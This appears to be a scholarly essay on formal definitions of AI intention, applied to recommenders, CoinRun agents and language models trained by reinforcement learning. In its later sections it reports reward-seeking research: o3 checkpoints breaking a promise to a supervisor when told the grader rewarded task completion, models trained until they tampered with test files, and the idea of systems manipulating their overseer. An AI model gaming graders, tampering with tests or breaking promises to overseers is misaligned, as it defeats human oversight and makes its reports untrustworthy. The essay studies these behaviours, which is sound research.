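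The minimality condition on settings has an odd effect when a group is small. Suppose 40 per cent of users prefer comedy, 35 per cent drama and 5 per cent horror, while 20 per cent fall asleep, and that addictive content costs 0.1 to license. The addictive policy earns 0.9 and comedy earns 0.6. Guaranteeing that drama lovers watch would raise comedy's payoff to 0.95, which is more than the addictive policy earns, so no minimal list includes the horror fans. The system therefore does not intend them to watch, even though it makes them watch and profits from it. But if the modeller divides the drama lovers into seven types of 5 per cent each, guaranteeing that any six of the eight small groups watch is just enough for comedy to match the addictive policy. Since the horror fans can be one of the six, the system now does intend them to watch. It is hard to believe that this intention could depend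 on how finely the modeller classified drama fans.

### Intention and causation

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model (Theorem 7). The term comes from the theory of causation that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also use. Suppose Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered either way, yet Suzy's throw surely caused it. The theory captures this by letting us hold other facts as they were. Given that Billy did not throw, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw. In general, a decision is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and if, with some such facts held in place, a different decision would have prevented the outcome.

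To prove Theorem 7, suppose the outcome in a setting on the list would have been the same under the alternative policy. Guaranteeing the outcome in that setting then changes nothing for the alternative policy, so we can remove the setting from the list without affecting the inequality. This contradicts the assumption that the list is minimal. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same whatever it did, such as a user falling asleep.

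This argument establishes more than actual causation because it holds no other facts fixed. It requires that the alternative policy would have changed the outcome, which is too strict in Suzy's case. Suppose she wants the bottle broken and thinks there is an even chance that Billy is standing by to throw if she doesn't. She throws, and her rock shatters the bottle. If Billy was there, Definition 6 implies that she did not intentionally cause the bottle to shatter, since it would have shattered anyway. No court would accept the same conclusion if she had shot a person with a rifle while Billy stood by to do so.

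The best reply is to consider every setting Suzy thought possible. In those without Billy, her throw decides whether the bottle breaks, and she intends it to break there, so we can still say that she threw in order to break it. This reading treats intention as a feature of the choice she made before she knew the setting. It therefore fits the idea of the intention with which somebody acts better than it fits the phrase "intentionally causes", which is about what she actually brought about.

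### What the arrows rule out

Theorem 10 applies to the diagram alone, without its equations or probabilities. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the diagram must contain a path of arrows from the decision to that outcome and on to a utility node. Otherwise, the agent either cannot influence the outcome or has no reason to care about it. In the diagram of Bob's fire, arrows run from his decision to the insurance money and from the money to his utility. Another arrow runs from his decision to Alice's car, but no arrows lead from the car, so he cannot have intended to destroy it, whatever the equations and probabilities are.

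Theorem 11 is the converse, with an important qualification. For any diagram that has such a path, there are *some* equations and probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome. To prove it, Ward and colleagues make each variable along the path copy the one before it, so that a high decision produces a high outcome and a high utility. This means that nobody can find a stricter test that looks only at the arrows. (In the conference version, Ward and colleagues number Theorems 7, 10 and 11 as 10, 13 and 14.)

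An outcome can lie on a path to an agent's utility without the agent intending it. The man who bombs his own plane for the insurance dislikes the deaths on board, so an arrow runs from the deaths to his utility. But if the deaths were certain to happen anyway, bombing the plane would still be worth 80 to him and shopping −19. He would still choose the bomb, so he does not intend the deaths, although the diagram allows for that intention. The same path test applies to *instrumental control incentives*, a related concept about whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable.

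### Two faults in the 2018 definition

Under the 2018 definition, an agent that intends to affect a variable intends it to take the best value the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that this rule can treat an outcome the agent cannot influence as intended, and can leave out the outcome the agent acted to bring about.

Both problems appear if we record sleepers separately. Suppose a sleeping user leaves the app on all night, which is worth 5, while ordinary watching is still worth 1. With the original proportions, always showing addictive content earns 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, and always showing comedy earns 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. If watch-time were going to be the same anyway, comedy would also earn 1.8, so the system intends to affect watch-time. The best possible value of watch-time is the overnight session, so the 2018 definition implies that the system intends overnight sessions, which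 it cannot cause, and does not intend ordinary watching, the outcome its policy is meant to produce. Definition 6 gives the opposite and more sensible answer, because guaranteeing ordinary watching for drama lovers raises the value of showing comedy from 1.4 to 1.8.

Selecting outcomes that the agent cannot influence is a fault. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the example of a football spectator, who cannot intend a result for his team unless he believes he can affect it. The fault also conflicts with the informal idea that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from, since the recommender's choice makes no difference to who falls asleep.

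Some of these problems, though, come from applying a definition written mainly for single actions to a whole policy. Suppose the mines lie to the east 60 per cent of the time. If we assess the spy's policy as a whole, the best single direction for a submarine is east, so under the 2018 rule she never intends one to go west. But the rule gives the right answer if we assess her after she has seen that the mines lie to the west. This defence doesn't work for the recommender, which may have no way to tell who is about to fall asleep.

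The complaint about missed reasons partly reflects a difference in what the two definitions capture. Suppose an archer gets 10 points for the bullseye and 5 for the outer ring. She hits the bullseye 20 per cent of the time and the ring 60 per cent, and the effort of shooting takes away 1 point, so shooting is worth 4 points on average. Under the 2018 definition she intends to hit the bullseye. Under Definition 6 she also intends to hit the ring in the settings where she hits it, because getting only the 2 points she expects from bullseyes, or only the 3 she expects from the ring, without shooting would still be worse than shooting. Most people would say that she was aiming at the bullseye. The 2018 definition seems to capture what an agent most hopes for, while Definition 6 captures which results made the attempt worthwhile. Those results are closer to the outcomes the agent acted for, and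 in the recommender's case they are clearly more useful to know.

The definitions agree on one point. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable in the 2018 sense, it intentionally causes that variable's outcome in at least one setting.

### Several agents

Ward and colleagues consider only one agent. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) had already extended the 2018 definition to *structural causal games*, in which several agents each have their own decision and utility nodes. This version starts with a policy for each agent. To find out what one agent intends by a decision, we compare that decision with the alternatives by that agent's own utility, while holding the other agents' policies fixed. The other agents' actions may still change if their policies depend on what this agent does.

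In their example, one robot may move quickly, and a second robot patrols if it sees the first moving quickly. The patrol obstructs the first robot, which then gets a utility of 0. Hammond and colleagues find that the second robot does not intend the obstruction, which is a side effect. The second robot would have no reason to patrol if its own utility were the same anyway, so its own utility is a minimal set by itself. An agent's own utility always passes this test when its decision is strictly better than the alternatives, so the interesting results concern the variables between the decision and the utility.

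Hammond and colleagues also assume that the model describes the game correctly and that every agent knows this, so the model does not represent an agent's private beliefs. They suggest that such a view may suit an arbiter, a system designer or some other third party. Unless we relax the assumption, the model cannot represent a mistaken agent, such as Louis when he fails to recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. They keep the rule that selects the best possible value, so the spy and recommender problems also arise in games.

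### Ashton's requirements

Ashton approaches intention from criminal law and lists requirements for a definition that programmers and courts could use. The 2021 version of the list has twelve items, and Ward and colleagues discuss seven of them. They say Definition 6 meets all seven except the one about side effects.

| Requirement | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result | Yes | The decision must be an actual cause in the agent's own model |
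| The result need only be foreseeable, not likely | Yes | Any probability above zero will do |
| Foresight and causation depend on the agent's own view | Yes | The model represents the agent's beliefs |
| Intention does not depend on success | Yes | It depends on those beliefs and not on what happens |
| An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means | Yes | A guarantee of the means would let the agent skip it |
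| An agent can indirectly intend side effects | No | The definition covers only direct intention |
| Intending a future result requires a commitment to act | Yes | The agent chooses a whole policy, which settles its later decisions |

Under Definition 6, the man who fires at his enemy from a great distance intends to kill him if killing him is his only reason for shooting. The recommender does not intend horror fans to watch when they are rare, because it can cover the licence fee without them. If they made up a fifth of the audience, and comedy and drama lovers three tenths each, the system would need the horror fans to cover the fee and would intend them to watch.

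The claim about means holds for the coffee-fetching robot because its diagram is a single chain, from beans to espresso machine to coffee. If the robot decides on each step separately, the reference set must also contain a policy that skips only the step in question. Otherwise, guaranteeing that step may not make any alternative policy as good as the robot's own.

The requirement about the agent's own view may be hard to apply to trained systems. Ashton thinks this view is easier to examine in algorithms than in human defendants, because we can look inside them. But he notes that model-free reinforcement learning, which has mastered many games, may never explicitly predict the results of an action. Such a program may have no causal model for us to find. The point about commitment is easier to accept. Ashton says an algorithm with a fixed policy is arguably committed to its future behaviour,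 though the argument seems weaker for one that keeps learning after release.

Ward and colleagues deliberately leave side effects out of their definition, but the omission matters a good deal for Ashton's purposes. He expects algorithms to do criminal harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, because they pursue a narrow objective without much common sense. He also points out that a court can establish oblique intention without identifying exactly what the algorithm was aiming at, which would help when nobody is sure what a system has learned to pursue.

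His own definition of *direct* intent also doesn't use a utility function. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, and could foresee causing it. It also requires either that the agent aimed at the result or that the agent thought some alternative was less likely to cause it. This last option makes the definition much easier to apply but far too broad for the present purpose, because it is difficult to exclude side effects without some measure of what the agent wants. For example, Bob knew that Alice's car was less likely to burn if he left his garage alone, so under this definition he would directly intend its destruction.

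### Who draws the diagram

Definition 6 does have such a measure, and Theorem 10 shows how much the attribution of intention depends on it. During training, the CoinRun agent always got the coin when it reached the end of the level. If we draw one arrow from reaching the end to getting the coin and another from getting the coin to the utility node, the agent can intend to get the coin, and to reach the end as a means to it. If we instead draw the arrow to the utility node from reaching the end, with none from getting the coin, the agent cannot have intended to get the coin. This conclusion follows from the choice of arrows alone, without probabilities or further facts about the agent.

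The same is true of the firm that wants viewers to enjoy its programmes. If its engineers draw enjoyment as a variable that the recommender's choice affects but that affects nothing else, including watch-time, the system cannot intend viewers to enjoy anything, even though the firm does. If they add an arrow from enjoyment to watch-time, because they assume people watch what they like, the system can intend enjoyment as a means. So a system may be unable to intend what its designers intend, or able to intend it only as a means.

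Ward and colleagues mention that results like Theorem 10 can help with *path-specific objectives*, which change what an agent has an incentive to influence. An engineer who does not want a system to intend to change its users' opinions might try to remove every path from its decision through those opinions to the utility node. But if the diagram shows the specified objective, Theorem 10 rules out the intention only for an agent whose utility is that objective. A trained agent may pursue something else, as in CoinRun, where the agent went to the end of a level even though the reward gave no credit for reaching it without the coin.

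Someone who uses Definition 6 must therefore know or assume what the agent's utility depends on. Ward and colleagues also define *behavioural intention*, which uses changes in a system's policy and needs no utility node. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy under every intervention and changes policy only when it gains by doing so (Theorem 14).

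## The view that a system intends what its specified objective rewards

On the view that a system intends what its specified objective rewards, the utility node represents that objective. Much of the view's appeal is that the objective is written down, so people who disagree about what a system intends can apply the same test to the same formula. For language models trained by reinforcement learning, this formula is usually short. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives it as the average reward for the model's responses, minus a penalty that grows as the model diverges from a fixed reference model.

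Engineers can also work out what a good policy for the objective would do before they deploy or even train the system, and change the objective if they don't like the answer. The objective ought to predict behaviour, since training searches for policies that score well on it. If the search succeeds, the trained policy is close to the best one for the objective, so someone who knows the objective can predict much of the system's behaviour without looking inside it. We often work out what people want in a similar way, by finding the aims that make sense of what they do.

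The function that assigns numbers to outcomes should sensibly copy only the reward from the training formula, leaving out the penalty for drifting from an earlier model. That penalty depends on the probabilities that the model gives to its responses, not on what happens as a result, so it doesn't fit naturally in a function of outcomes. Including it would also imply that a chatbot intends to resemble an earlier chatbot, which presumably nobody wants to conclude.

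### What an objective gives a system an incentive to control

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the most developed analysis of this kind. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people choose well. The paper uses them to predict what a machine learning system will do if its developers train it to optimise a given objective in a given environment. In one example, an algorithm recommends posts to a user, and its designers reward it for clicks. They want it to match the user's interests, but not to polarise the user so that the clicks become easier to predict. In a simple diagram of this case, the choice of posts affects clicks both directly and through the user's opinions.

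An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable exists if the best policies for the objective gain or lose by the way the decision affects that variable. To test for one, we keep the decision that an optimal policy makes, but give the variable X the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected utility, given what the agent observed:

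EU(with X as under d) ≠ EU

Suppose that political posts polarise the user and apolitical posts do not. A polarised user clicks on a political post with probability 0.6, and a moderate user with probability 0.4. Either user clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.3. The policy that maximises clicks is to show political posts, which gives a click probability of 0.6. If we keep the political posts but give the user the opinions they would have had after apolitical ones, the click probability drops to 0.4. So there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

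The system intends the clicks but not the polarisation. To test this, we ask whether it would still show political posts if the user were going to end up polarised anyway. It would, because even a polarised user clicks on apolitical posts only 30 per cent of the time. Polarisation increases the clicks that political posts bring, but it is not the reason for showing them. If polarised users clicked on apolitical posts 70 per cent of the time, the system would have no need to show political posts to a user who would end up polarised anyway, so it would intend the polarisation as well.

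An agent can have an instrumental control incentive over something it would rather avoid. The man who bombs his own plane for the insurance expects a utility of 80, but he would expect 100 if the people on board fared as they would have if he had gone shopping instead. He therefore has an instrumental control incentive over their deaths, although he does not intend them. Everitt and colleagues describe the 2015 definition of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues as more refined than the instrumental control incentive, because it includes only the variables that determine what the best policy does, though they also think it lacks a proper formal statement.

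The larger difference is that an intention belongs to a particular agent, whereas an incentive can be derived from the task alone. The calculation about polarisation used an optimal policy, not a trained one, so its result would be the same if the developers never built the system or if training produced a policy that behaved quite differently. Everitt and colleagues do not claim that a trained system intends whatever it has an incentive to control. Reading their analysis as a theory of intention extends it by assuming that the specified objective is the agent's utility function, that the trained policy is at least close to optimal for it, and that the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect match the designers' diagram.

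Engineers who only want a better objective do not need most of this. In the example of the posts, they could reward the algorithm for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a separate model of the user's original preferences to make the predictions. This model must predict how the original user would respond, for example by estimating how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one on offer. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the reward, but the algorithm would still have an incentive to choose posts that the user is likely to want. The analysis requires only the arrows of the diagram, which often follow from the design of the agent and its objective. However, the arrows alone do not show which of two incentives is stronger.

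### The coin and the end of the level

A smaller version of the coin game illustrates the move from incentives to intentions. The agent either stays where it is or moves right, which incurs a penalty of 1 and takes it to the end of the level. Let E be 1 if the agent reaches the end and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if it gets the coin and 0 otherwise. In training, the coin is always at the end, so C = E.

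Suppose the agent's utility is the specified objective, which gives 10 for the coin. The diagram has arrows from the decision to E, from E to C, and from C to the utility node. Another arrow runs directly from the decision to the utility node and represents the penalty of 1 for going right. Going right is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and staying is worth 0.

Suppose instead that the agent's utility is 10 for reaching the end, whatever happens to the coin. The diagram is the same, except that the arrow for the 10 points runs from E to the utility node, and no arrow leaves C. Going right is still worth 9, and staying is worth 0.

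Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, the agent loses its reason to move if holding some results fixed makes staying worth at least 9.

| What we hold fixed, as if the agent had gone right | Value of staying, utility for the coin | Value of staying, utility for the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The agent gets the coin | 10 | 0 |
| The agent reaches the end | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

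If the agent's utility is for the coin, fixing the coin raises the value of staying to 10, which is more than 9, so the agent intends to get the coin. Fixing the end also raises the value of staying to 10, because an agent at the end has the coin. The agent therefore also intends to reach the end, as a means to the coin.

When the utility is for reaching the end, fixing the end raises the value of staying to 10, so the agent intends to reach the end. Fixing the coin leaves the value of staying at 0, and the agent would still prefer 9. Fixing both gives 10, but that set is not minimal because fixing the end is enough. The coin is therefore a side effect, like Alice's car. Ward and colleagues' Definition 6 gives the same answers in both cases, because the game has only one setting and their guarantee then works like an ordinary intervention.

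These two agents are indistinguishable in training because both always go right. Their utility functions also assign the same value to every world that can occur in training, because in each of those worlds the agent either reaches the end and gets the coin or does neither. The functions differ only for worlds in which it does one without the other. Whether the agent intended to get the coin depends on a comparison with one of these worlds, in which the agent stays put but still gets the coin. The reward function assigns 10 to that outcome, but the agent never received that reward, so its training did not depend on it.

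Many other utility functions would fit equally well. We could divide the 10 points between the coin and the end in any proportion, and going right would still be worth 9. The agent would intend to reach the end under every division, because reaching it brings all 10 points. It would intend to get the coin only if the coin itself were worth at least 9 points.

Both definitions take the utility function as an input, so we can't use either to choose among these candidates. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions depend on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right. They are thinking mainly of choices such as which alternatives to include, where one can often appeal to what people would normally do. In the coin game, the choice of model is itself in dispute. If we put the coin in the utility node and then conclude that the agent intended to get the coin, we restate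 the view without supporting it. Support would have to come from facts about how training works or about what the trained policy does.

### When the objective is not what the designers wanted

Designers often specify the wrong objective, as the firm does when it rewards its recommender for watch-time. This is a problem for the firm, but less clearly one for the view. On this view, the system intended people to watch, while the firm intended them to enjoy what they watched, which is a sensible account of the case.

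The account also fits an example in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, well. Developers reward a model both for putting its final answer in a box and for getting the answer right. The model can easily box its answers, but the problems are too hard for it to solve. The reward for format climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, and the model produces neat, confident, wrong answers.

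Suppose each part of the reward is worth 1 point. If the answer were going to appear in a box anyway, a policy that ignored the format would do just as well, so the model intends to put its answer in a box. If the answer were going to be wrong anyway, nothing would change, because it would be wrong whatever the model did. So the model does not intend to get the answer right, even though the objective rewards that too. This suggests amending the view slightly, so that a system intends the rewarded outcomes that its policy can bring about.

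What an objective rewards is also not obvious. We could say that the CoinRun objective rewards getting the coin, or that the agent gets reward from training and the coin is how it gets it. Let R be 1 if the reward arrives and 0 if it doesn't, with R = C in training. If the agent's utility depends on R, it intends to get the reward, and to reach the end and get the coin as means to the reward. If its utility depends on C, it intends to reach the end and get the coin, and the reward is a side effect.

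"The system intends what its objective rewards" could mean that the system intends to get the reward, or that it intends the outcome being rewarded, such as collecting a coin. These differ once the system finds a way to get the reward without the coin, such as tampering with the score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced system would try to manipulate its objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that one can describe this as an instrumental control incentive on the objective function or on the overseer's behaviour.

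### Do trained systems pursue their reward?

Training does not guarantee a policy that maximises the specified objective, or even one that pursues it. The CoinRun agent kept running to the end after the researchers had moved the coin. In the smaller game, going right carries a penalty of 1. If the agent's utility function values the coin, going right when the coin is not there is worth −1, and staying is worth 0. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's Definition 4.1, the agent then did not even intend to go right, so the definition treats a skilful run as unintentional, like an epileptic seizure.

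A defender of the view could reply that the agent intended to get the coin but wrongly believed it was at the end of the level. But the coin was in plain sight, and if an agent keeps this belief in every level, whatever it sees, the belief is hard to distinguish from a desire to reach the end.

CoinRun is a simple game, and more capable systems might be different. In an essay for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, review several predictions about them. Some people expect powerful systems to pursue reward for its own sake. Others think that reward merely shapes a collection of habits that depend on context, or that systems may end up with almost arbitrary long-term goals. A system of any of these kinds could do very well in training. (Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" only as a way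 to predict behaviour, and do not claim that anything inside the system looks like one.)

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls the pursuit of reward a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, but finds that the same reasons favour several similar goals. For example, a system might seek strong reinforcement for each individual action instead of high reward over a whole episode.

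The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A language model's *grader* is the automated process that scores its output. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one that tries to satisfy the developers. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They measured how "reward-seeking" the model was by how closely its behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

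The researchers had to make the grader's preferences conflict with another party's because models that learned only one party's preferences tended to assume that the others shared them. For example, a model might adopt the grader's favourite coding style because it thinks its users would like that style too.

Researchers showed documents about what the grader rewarded to partly trained versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish its task. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version had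 broken the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so its behaviour changed mainly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

The pattern extended beyond promises to neutral preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, which the researchers tested on 14 coding evaluations. Over the run, the models sided with the grader more often, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. A separate paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), found that as this kind of training went on, o3 and newer OpenAI models reasoned more about how their environment graded or rewarded them.

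Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing software tests until they learned to tamper with the test files. On one measure of coding style, the shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned tampering, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than how to tamper with test files.

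These results are fairly good evidence for a version of the view in which the utility node contains reward itself. The researchers could not tell whether the models sought the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim. That uncertainty matters less here because direct intention covers means as well as ends.

But the same results count against the view as a general rule. The early and late versions of o3 came from a single training run. If the specified objective alone determined what a system intends, it is hard to see why one version should respond so much more strongly to the grader than the other. The late version also acted on its beliefs about the grader, which the researchers had made up, rather than on what the grader had in fact rewarded. This is roughly what one would expect of an agent with a subjective intention to get reward, and not of one that had simply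 come to want the things its training rewarded.

The evidence is limited to one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. The researchers tested their method on models that they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in nearly every comparison. But a model that they had trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly in three of the four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, though it still shows that a single result can be misleading.

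### The objective as a default

A defender can make the weaker claim that the specified objective is our best guess at the system's goal until we have evidence of another. This is reasonable because, if we were free to invent a utility function, we could attribute almost any intention to a system. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also relied on a default when they assumed that Hank was unlikely to want anyone dead. We can still abandon the default when an agent runs past the coin.

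The default's reliability depends on what varied in training. Suppose that in a tenth of the training levels the coin lies at the agent's starting point, so that it can collect the coin by staying put. An agent that always goes right earns −1 in these levels and 9 in the others, for an average of 8. An agent that goes to the coin wherever it is earns 10 in these levels and 9 in the others, for an average of 9.1. Training now favours going to the coin, and if the trained agent averages about 9.1, we have some reason to think that it intends to get the coin rather than to reach the end of the level.

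In the original game, by contrast, evidence of another goal was missing only because nobody had yet moved the coin. Under the default, we would have said that the agent intended to get the coin, though its training gave us at least as much reason to say that it intended only to reach the end.

More varied training will not distinguish every pair of candidates, however. The reward follows the coin wherever the designers put it, so an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants the reward score the same in all these levels. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about language models. A reward-seeking model that correctly anticipates its grader earns high reward, so training does not penalise it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay by Mallen and Shlegeris, argues that systems that behave identically in training can produce radically different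 outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated them. To tell the two agents apart, a tester would have to separate the reward from the coin, or at least persuade the agent that they had separated. Højmark and colleagues used this kind of persuasion when they gave o3 false beliefs about its grader.

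## The view that a trained policy has an intention of its own

On this view, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was trying to do what it did, regardless of what its designers wanted. The specified objective explains how the agent came to behave that way, much as a person's upbringing may explain her ambitions, but it does not determine what the agent intends. Both main definitions of intention require a utility function, and nobody wrote one down for the trained policy. Ward and colleagues therefore offer another definition, *behavioural intention*, which uses only what a system does.

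### Reading an intention from behaviour

Suppose Alice's neighbour sees her water her plants every evening and wonders whether she does it to make them grow or because she enjoys watering. He could install a sprinkler that keeps the plants healthy whatever she does, and see whether she stops. If she stops, she was presumably watering them to make them grow. He can find this out without knowing beforehand what she values.

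To make the test general, Ward and colleagues represent a system as a *policy oracle*, a function that takes an environment and returns the policy the system would follow in it. Let M be the original environment and Γ the oracle, so that Γ(M) is the system's actual policy, π. Let M′ be the same environment with some of the results of π guaranteed in certain settings, as in Definition 6. Under Definition 13, the system behaviourally intends an outcome in a setting if the outcome belongs to a set of guaranteed results that meets two conditions:

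- Guaranteeing the set changes the system's policy, so that Γ(M′) ≠ Γ(M).
- Guaranteeing fewer results, or the same results in fewer settings, would not change it.

The model describes the world as it is, not as the agent believes it to be.

The system must be able to respond to the guarantee. If the neighbour buries the sprinkler and Alice never finds out, she will keep watering, and he will learn nothing about her reasons. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish *pre-policy* interventions, which an agent can take into account when choosing its policy, from *post-policy* interventions, which come after it has chosen. Behavioural intention requires pre-policy interventions.

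### Why the definitions agree for an ideal agent

Behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two assumptions (Theorem 14). First, the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention. Second, the agent follows π instead of an alternative π′ only if π gives it strictly more utility, so it follows π′ when the two are equally good. We can think of π′ as the agent's default, such as staying indoors.

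The proof depends on the fact that a guarantee makes no difference to an agent that sticks to π, because it guarantees only what π would have produced anyway. If Alice goes on watering, her plants grow just as they would have done without the sprinkler. Writing EU′ for expected utility once the guarantee is in place, we have

EU′(π) = EU(π)

Suppose the guarantee makes the agent switch from π to π′. Because the agent is optimal, π′ must be at least as good as π in the changed environment, so EU′(π′) ≥ EU′(π) = EU(π). This is the inequality in Definition 6, so the guarantee also passes the test for subjective intention.

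Now suppose instead that the inequality holds. If EU′(π′) is greater than EU(π), then π is no longer the best policy and an optimal agent abandons it. If they are equal, the agent switches to π′ because of the assumption about ties. Either way its policy changes. The same guarantees therefore pass both tests, and so the minimal ones are the same as well. (If there are several alternatives, the reference set has to include whichever policy the agent switches to.)

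The assumption about ties affects the result. Suppose watering takes Alice no effort. Once the sprinkler is running, watering and staying indoors are equally good for her, so Definition 6 counts the growth of the plants as intended. But if she keeps watering out of inertia, Definition 13 implies that she never intended it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a related attempt to detect agents by experiment, instead assumes that an agent ranks its policies in a fixed order and picks the first of those that are equally good. If watering came first in Alice's order, the behavioural test would miss her intention.

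### What the CoinRun agents did

The original CoinRun experiments date from 2021 and 2022, and the networks were small. Each training run took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. They trained their agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The agent chose its moves from the pixels of the current screen and had no memory of earlier screens. In training, touching the coin ended the episode.

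Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing so in just 2 per cent of the training levels made an agent much less likely to run past the coin in the test, and doing so in more levels reduced the chance further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022, averaging over ten training runs and testing each resulting agent on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level scored poorly when it was elsewhere. They scored almost exactly the same when the researchers made the coin invisible, which suggests that they were mostly hitting coins by accident. But agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to get them anywhere in the level.

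It is less clear whether the original agent ignored the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent, which got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid hazards. They also show it at the right-hand wall, jumping indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong worked for a company that was promoting its own training method, so these findings may deserve slightly less weight, but the result with the invisible coin is consistent with them.

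### Did the agent intend to get the coin?

Ward and colleagues apply Definition 13 to these results and conclude that the original agent did not intend to get the coin, because it carried on to the end of the level when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it. They find that the agent trained with coins in varied places did intend to get the coin, because it stopped heading for the end and went to the coin.

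Both verdicts are plausible, but the experiments did not run the definition's test. In that test, the agent is guaranteed to get the coin whatever it does. Langosco and colleagues instead moved the coin to random accessible places, where the agent still had to fetch it. Even a coin directly in front of the agent is a poor substitute for the guarantee, because if touching it ends the episode, we cannot see whether the agent would have gone on to the end of the level.

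A woman drives to her office every day. If her employer starts paying her whether or not she turns up, and she then stays at home, she was going there for the money. If the employer instead moves the office across town and she keeps driving to the old building, she either doesn't know about the move or goes there for some other reason. Her response to the move is good evidence about what she wants, even though nobody has guaranteed her anything.

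Moving the coin is like moving the office. The original agent ran past a coin it could see, so a utility for reaching the end describes it better than a utility for coins. Under that utility, the coin was a side effect even in training. The conclusion about the original agent therefore still holds, but it now depends on Definition 6 and on an inference about the agent's utility. It also assumes that the agent had the same utility in training and in the test.

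Even a proper guarantee might not have shown whether the agent intended to get the coin. CoinRun does not penalize running, so an agent whose only goal was the coin, and that was sure to get it, would be indifferent between running and standing still. If it ran, Definition 13 would wrongly imply that it had not intended to get the coin. The tester would have to penalize running during training and also show the guarantee on the screen, the agent's only source of information, in a form the agent had learned to respond to.

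Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that in principle they should check every minimal set of results that includes getting the coin, but this is infeasible. If each of the 100,000 training levels counts as a setting, the number of possible lists of settings for the coin alone has over 30,000 digits. They therefore claim only that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the agent to run to the end.

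This leaves open whether the agent valued the coin a little. If touching the coin ends the episode, an agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level would have to choose, and might run past the coin because it wanted the end more. But the agent that Armstrong and colleagues filmed at the wall had already reached the end and didn't go back for the coin, though it could have. Unless it had never learned to run left, it seems to have placed no value on the coin.

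The agent with varied training goes towards the coin in parts of the level where it had never found one before, and this is the relevant evidence that it intends to get the coin. Changing course when the coin moves is not enough to show that intention, because the agent would also change course if an enemy moved, without intending to meet the enemy.

### What the networks represent

Langosco and colleagues' agent has an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, whose estimates of the reward still to come help to train the actor. The critic looks like a natural place to find the agent's utility function because it assigns numbers to situations. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

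But the actor does not pursue what the critic values. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the end wall. When the researchers changed the game so that the agent could pass through this wall, an actor that shared the critic's valuation would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. A utility function taken from the critic would have led us to conclude that the agent intended to reach the wall, whereas its behaviour suggests that it was trying to get as far right as possible. Both goals fit the phrase "the end of the level", and they produced the same behaviour until the researchers changed the wall.

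*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Turner, 2023) later found something more like a goal inside a different network, one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had learned to look for cheese. The network pursued several goals depending on the context, and it contained circuits that tracked one of them. These representations were redundant and spread across the network, but altering them could send the agent to a different place in the maze without retraining.

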